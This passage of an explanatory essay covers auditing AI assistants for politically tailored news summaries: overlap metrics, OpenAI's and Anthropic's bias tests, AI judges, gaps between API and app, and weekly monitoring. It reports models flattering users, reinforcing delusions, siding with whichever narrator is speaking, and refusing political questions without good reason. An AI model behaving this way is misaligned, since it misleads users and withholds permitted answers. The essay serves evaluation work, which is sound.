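> On Monday, the president ordered 800 National Guard troops to Calder for 60 days to guard federal buildings (1, 2). The governor objected and sued, and a judge will hear the case on Friday (3, 4). In the ten days before the order, protesters set fire to two police cars and broke into the federal courthouse, and eleven officers were injured at protests (5, 6). Police made no arrests at 26 of 31 protests (7).

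> A federal judge will hear a case about troops in Calder on Friday (4). Over ten days, protesters set fire to two police cars and broke into the federal courthouse, and eleven officers were injured (5, 6). Police made no arrests at 26 of 31 protests (7). Violent crime fell 14% over the past year, though the murder rate is twice the national average (8, 9). Downtown shop owners had asked for troops (10).

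Both are accurate and equally dry, so a judge of tone would probably score both near zero and find no shift. But the first uses facts 1 to 7 and the second uses facts 4 to 10. They share four of the ten facts that appear in either:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{4}{10} = 40\%$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of facts in the two summaries. The top of the fraction counts facts in both, and the bottom counts facts in at least one.

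The baseline is again the assistant's own variation, because two default summaries of the same story won't match perfectly. If two default summaries typically share 70% of their facts, and summaries for a Democrat and a Republican share 40%, the political cue has reduced the overlap by 30 percentage points.

Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean a political tilt. Suppose people from both parties agree that facts 5, 6, 9 and 10 help supporters of the deployment and that facts 7, 8 and 11 help opponents. The first summary then has two facts that help supporters and one that helps opponents, and the second has four and two, so the ratio is the same. In contrast, of the two tilted summaries from the beginning of the Calder example, the supporter's version has four facts that help supporters and none that help opponents, while the opponent's version has three that help opponents and none that help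 supporters. An auditor needs to measure both overlap, to see whether readers have the same facts to argue about, and balance, to see which side the choice of facts helps.

The result also depends on how finely the auditor divides the facts. On the original list, the two tilted summaries share three facts out of twelve, or 25%. But fact 2 combines the length of the order with the troops' task, and each summary mentions a different one. If the auditor splits fact 2 in two, the summaries share two facts out of thirteen, or 15%. A single overlap figure therefore means little, but comparisons that use the same list are still valid.

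Simple counting also treats every fact as equally important. The second summary above omits who ordered the troops to Calder, which is much worse than omitting the cost. An auditor can give more weight to such facts and to whatever comes first.

Language models can do most of the counting. To find omissions, an auditor can check whether the summary contains each fact on the list. This is the reverse of the accuracy check that Xia and colleagues used on browser summaries.

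### OpenAI's slanted questions

The main developers already run political tests, though they designed them for other purposes. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. For example, the charged conservative question about the border begins "Our country is being invaded", while the neutral one is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

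An AI judge, GPT-5 in its thinking mode, scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five kinds of fault:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist;
- refusing to answer without good reason.

In the detailed results from October 2025, GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of the earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. The models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but moderately biased on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

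OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of answers showed signs of political bias. That percentage is based on all answers, including recipes and computer code, so it doesn't show how often answers about politics are biased. It could still mean up to 100,000 biased answers in every billion.

OpenAI's stated goal is for objectivity to be "invariant to prompt slant", which is close to invariance as defined here. But its questions hint at a user's politics only through their wording. The five versions of each question also ask for somewhat different information, so the answers should differ. The judge scores each answer separately, so two answers could both count as objective while emphasizing different facts. Real traffic presumably includes personalized answers, but scoring one answer can't show what another user would have received.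 OpenAI also left out web search, which most news summaries depend on.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of opposing requests, such as an argument for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans'. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, from persuasive essays to jokes. An AI judge scores even-handedness by checking whether the two answers are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. It separately records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused.

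Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without the standing instructions that developers give their products and ran the others with them. Anthropic says these instructions can noticeably change the results.

All these models are now old. Anthropic still tests for even-handedness, which has its own section in the September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its scores for election requests measure whether a model helps with legitimate requests and declines harmful ones, not whether its answers are slanted. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of these requests in Anthropic's 2026 test.

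The paired prompts are a good test of whether a model serves both sides equally well when they ask for different perspectives. They can't detect tailoring, because a model that argued enthusiastically for whichever side seemed to be asking could get an excellent score. The test also uses single short prompts, with no stored information about the user.

Both tests would be fairly easy to extend. An auditor could ask OpenAI's 100 neutral questions with a Democrat's memory, a Republican's memory or no memory attached, and compare the answers. Anthropic has published its prompts and instructions to the judge, so outsiders can adapt them.

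### How far to trust an AI judge

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of summaries, so nearly all of these tests depend on AI judges. Anthropic checked its main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against two others. Sonnet's verdicts on whether a pair was even-handed matched GPT-5's 92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1's 94% of the time. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

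These figures are less impressive than they look, because most pairs pass. The six models' average is about 90% even-handed, and two judges who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. AI judges can also agree and be wrong, because they learn from much the same text and may all regard a left-leaning phrase as ordinary English.

Disagreement between judges can be more revealing than agreement. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 and the Claude judges differed most when grading Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A judge with the same weakness would probably pass a polite news summary that leaves out half the story.

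A judge's consistent lean distorts its slant score for any single summary but cancels out of $D$, which compares answers to the same request. The bias doesn't cancel out if the judge is more sensitive to slant on one side than on the other. An auditor can check for this by planting known faults, such as deleting mention of the burned police cars from some summaries and the falling crime rate from others, and seeing whether the scores change by the same amount.

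### Raters from both parties

Human raters' errors differ in a predictable way. Under the hostile media effect, supporters and opponents of the deployment will each see the same summary as tilted against them. Having everyone rate both versions solves this.

Suppose the version for opponents is really at −1 and the version for supporters at +1. Supporters see everything as one point further left than it is, so they rate the two versions −2 and 0. Opponents see everything as one point further right, so they rate them 0 and +2. The groups disagree about both versions, but each finds the true gap of two points. To estimate each version's actual position, the auditor has to average the two groups' ratings and assume that their errors are equally large, which they may not be.

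Raters should also see the full list of facts before they judge a summary, so they can spot omissions. People from both parties are especially useful for deciding which facts help which side. An AI judge can then apply their labels to thousands of summaries.

### Testing the product instead of the model

API tests are cheap, but their results may not apply to the app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 twenty-turn conversations about conspiracies, delusions and fringe science with GPT-4o and GPT-5, some through the API and some in ChatGPT. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as it did in ChatGPT. With GPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction to API results.

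The sample was small and the topic wasn't politics, but Wang and colleagues found similar gaps in a larger study of seven chatbot systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Answers through the API were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average than answers in the chat apps. The largest gap was on a sycophancy test that gives a model one person's account of a moral dispute, then a version with the roles reversed, and checks whether it sides with the narrator both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28 percentage points more often in the chat app than through the API, and the fast version of Gemini 3 Flash 19 points more often. This behavior is close to political mirroring, so API tests could easily understate how much an app adapts to its readers.

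Wang and colleagues switched memory off, so memory can't explain these gaps. When they added versions of the products' standing instructions that had circulated publicly, the average gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The developers may have been running slightly different models in the two places, but outsiders can't check this.

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) discuss building a copy of a chatbot that is too hard to test directly, using the underlying model and the product's instructions. They warn that the copy may be meaningless if the auditor doesn't know both, and they recommend testing how closely it matches the original. For news summaries, a sensible compromise would be to test many stories and cues through the API, then repeat a random sample of those tests in the app. Repeating only the cases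 with large shifts would miss any adaptation that occurs only in the app.

App tests also need more repetition because answers vary more in apps. A company's terms of service may forbid automated use of its app, even for research.

### Testing again after updates

A result applies to an assistant as it was on the day of the test. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results for GPT-5 from early October 2025 with mid-August results from SpiralBench, co-author Sam Paech's earlier test of the same kinds of behavior. The ratio of harmful to good behavior went from about ten to one in August to roughly the reverse in October, although the model's name in the API had not changed.

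Two products can use the same name for different models at the same time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT received a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex, OpenAI's coding product, kept the July version. An audit report should therefore give the product and the date as well as the model.

Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that researchers should replace occasional audits with continuous ones. Their AI Watchman project sends models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion pills, the project recorded a week-long rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion. Metaxa and Engler think such changes may reflect company policy but say they can't prove it.

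A surprising result may also be due to chance. At the usual 5% threshold, a weekly test of one unchanging topic would produce two or three false alarms a year, and a test of 300 such topics would produce about fifteen every week. An auditor should repeat the test with fresh requests before publishing a surprising result.

Monitoring could use both a fixed set of archived stories, so that results can be compared from month to month, and a new set each month, which the developer can't have trained on. The auditor should also save every summary. Updates to the AI judge can change the scores even when the assistant hasn't changed, so each new version should first rescore a sample of old summaries.
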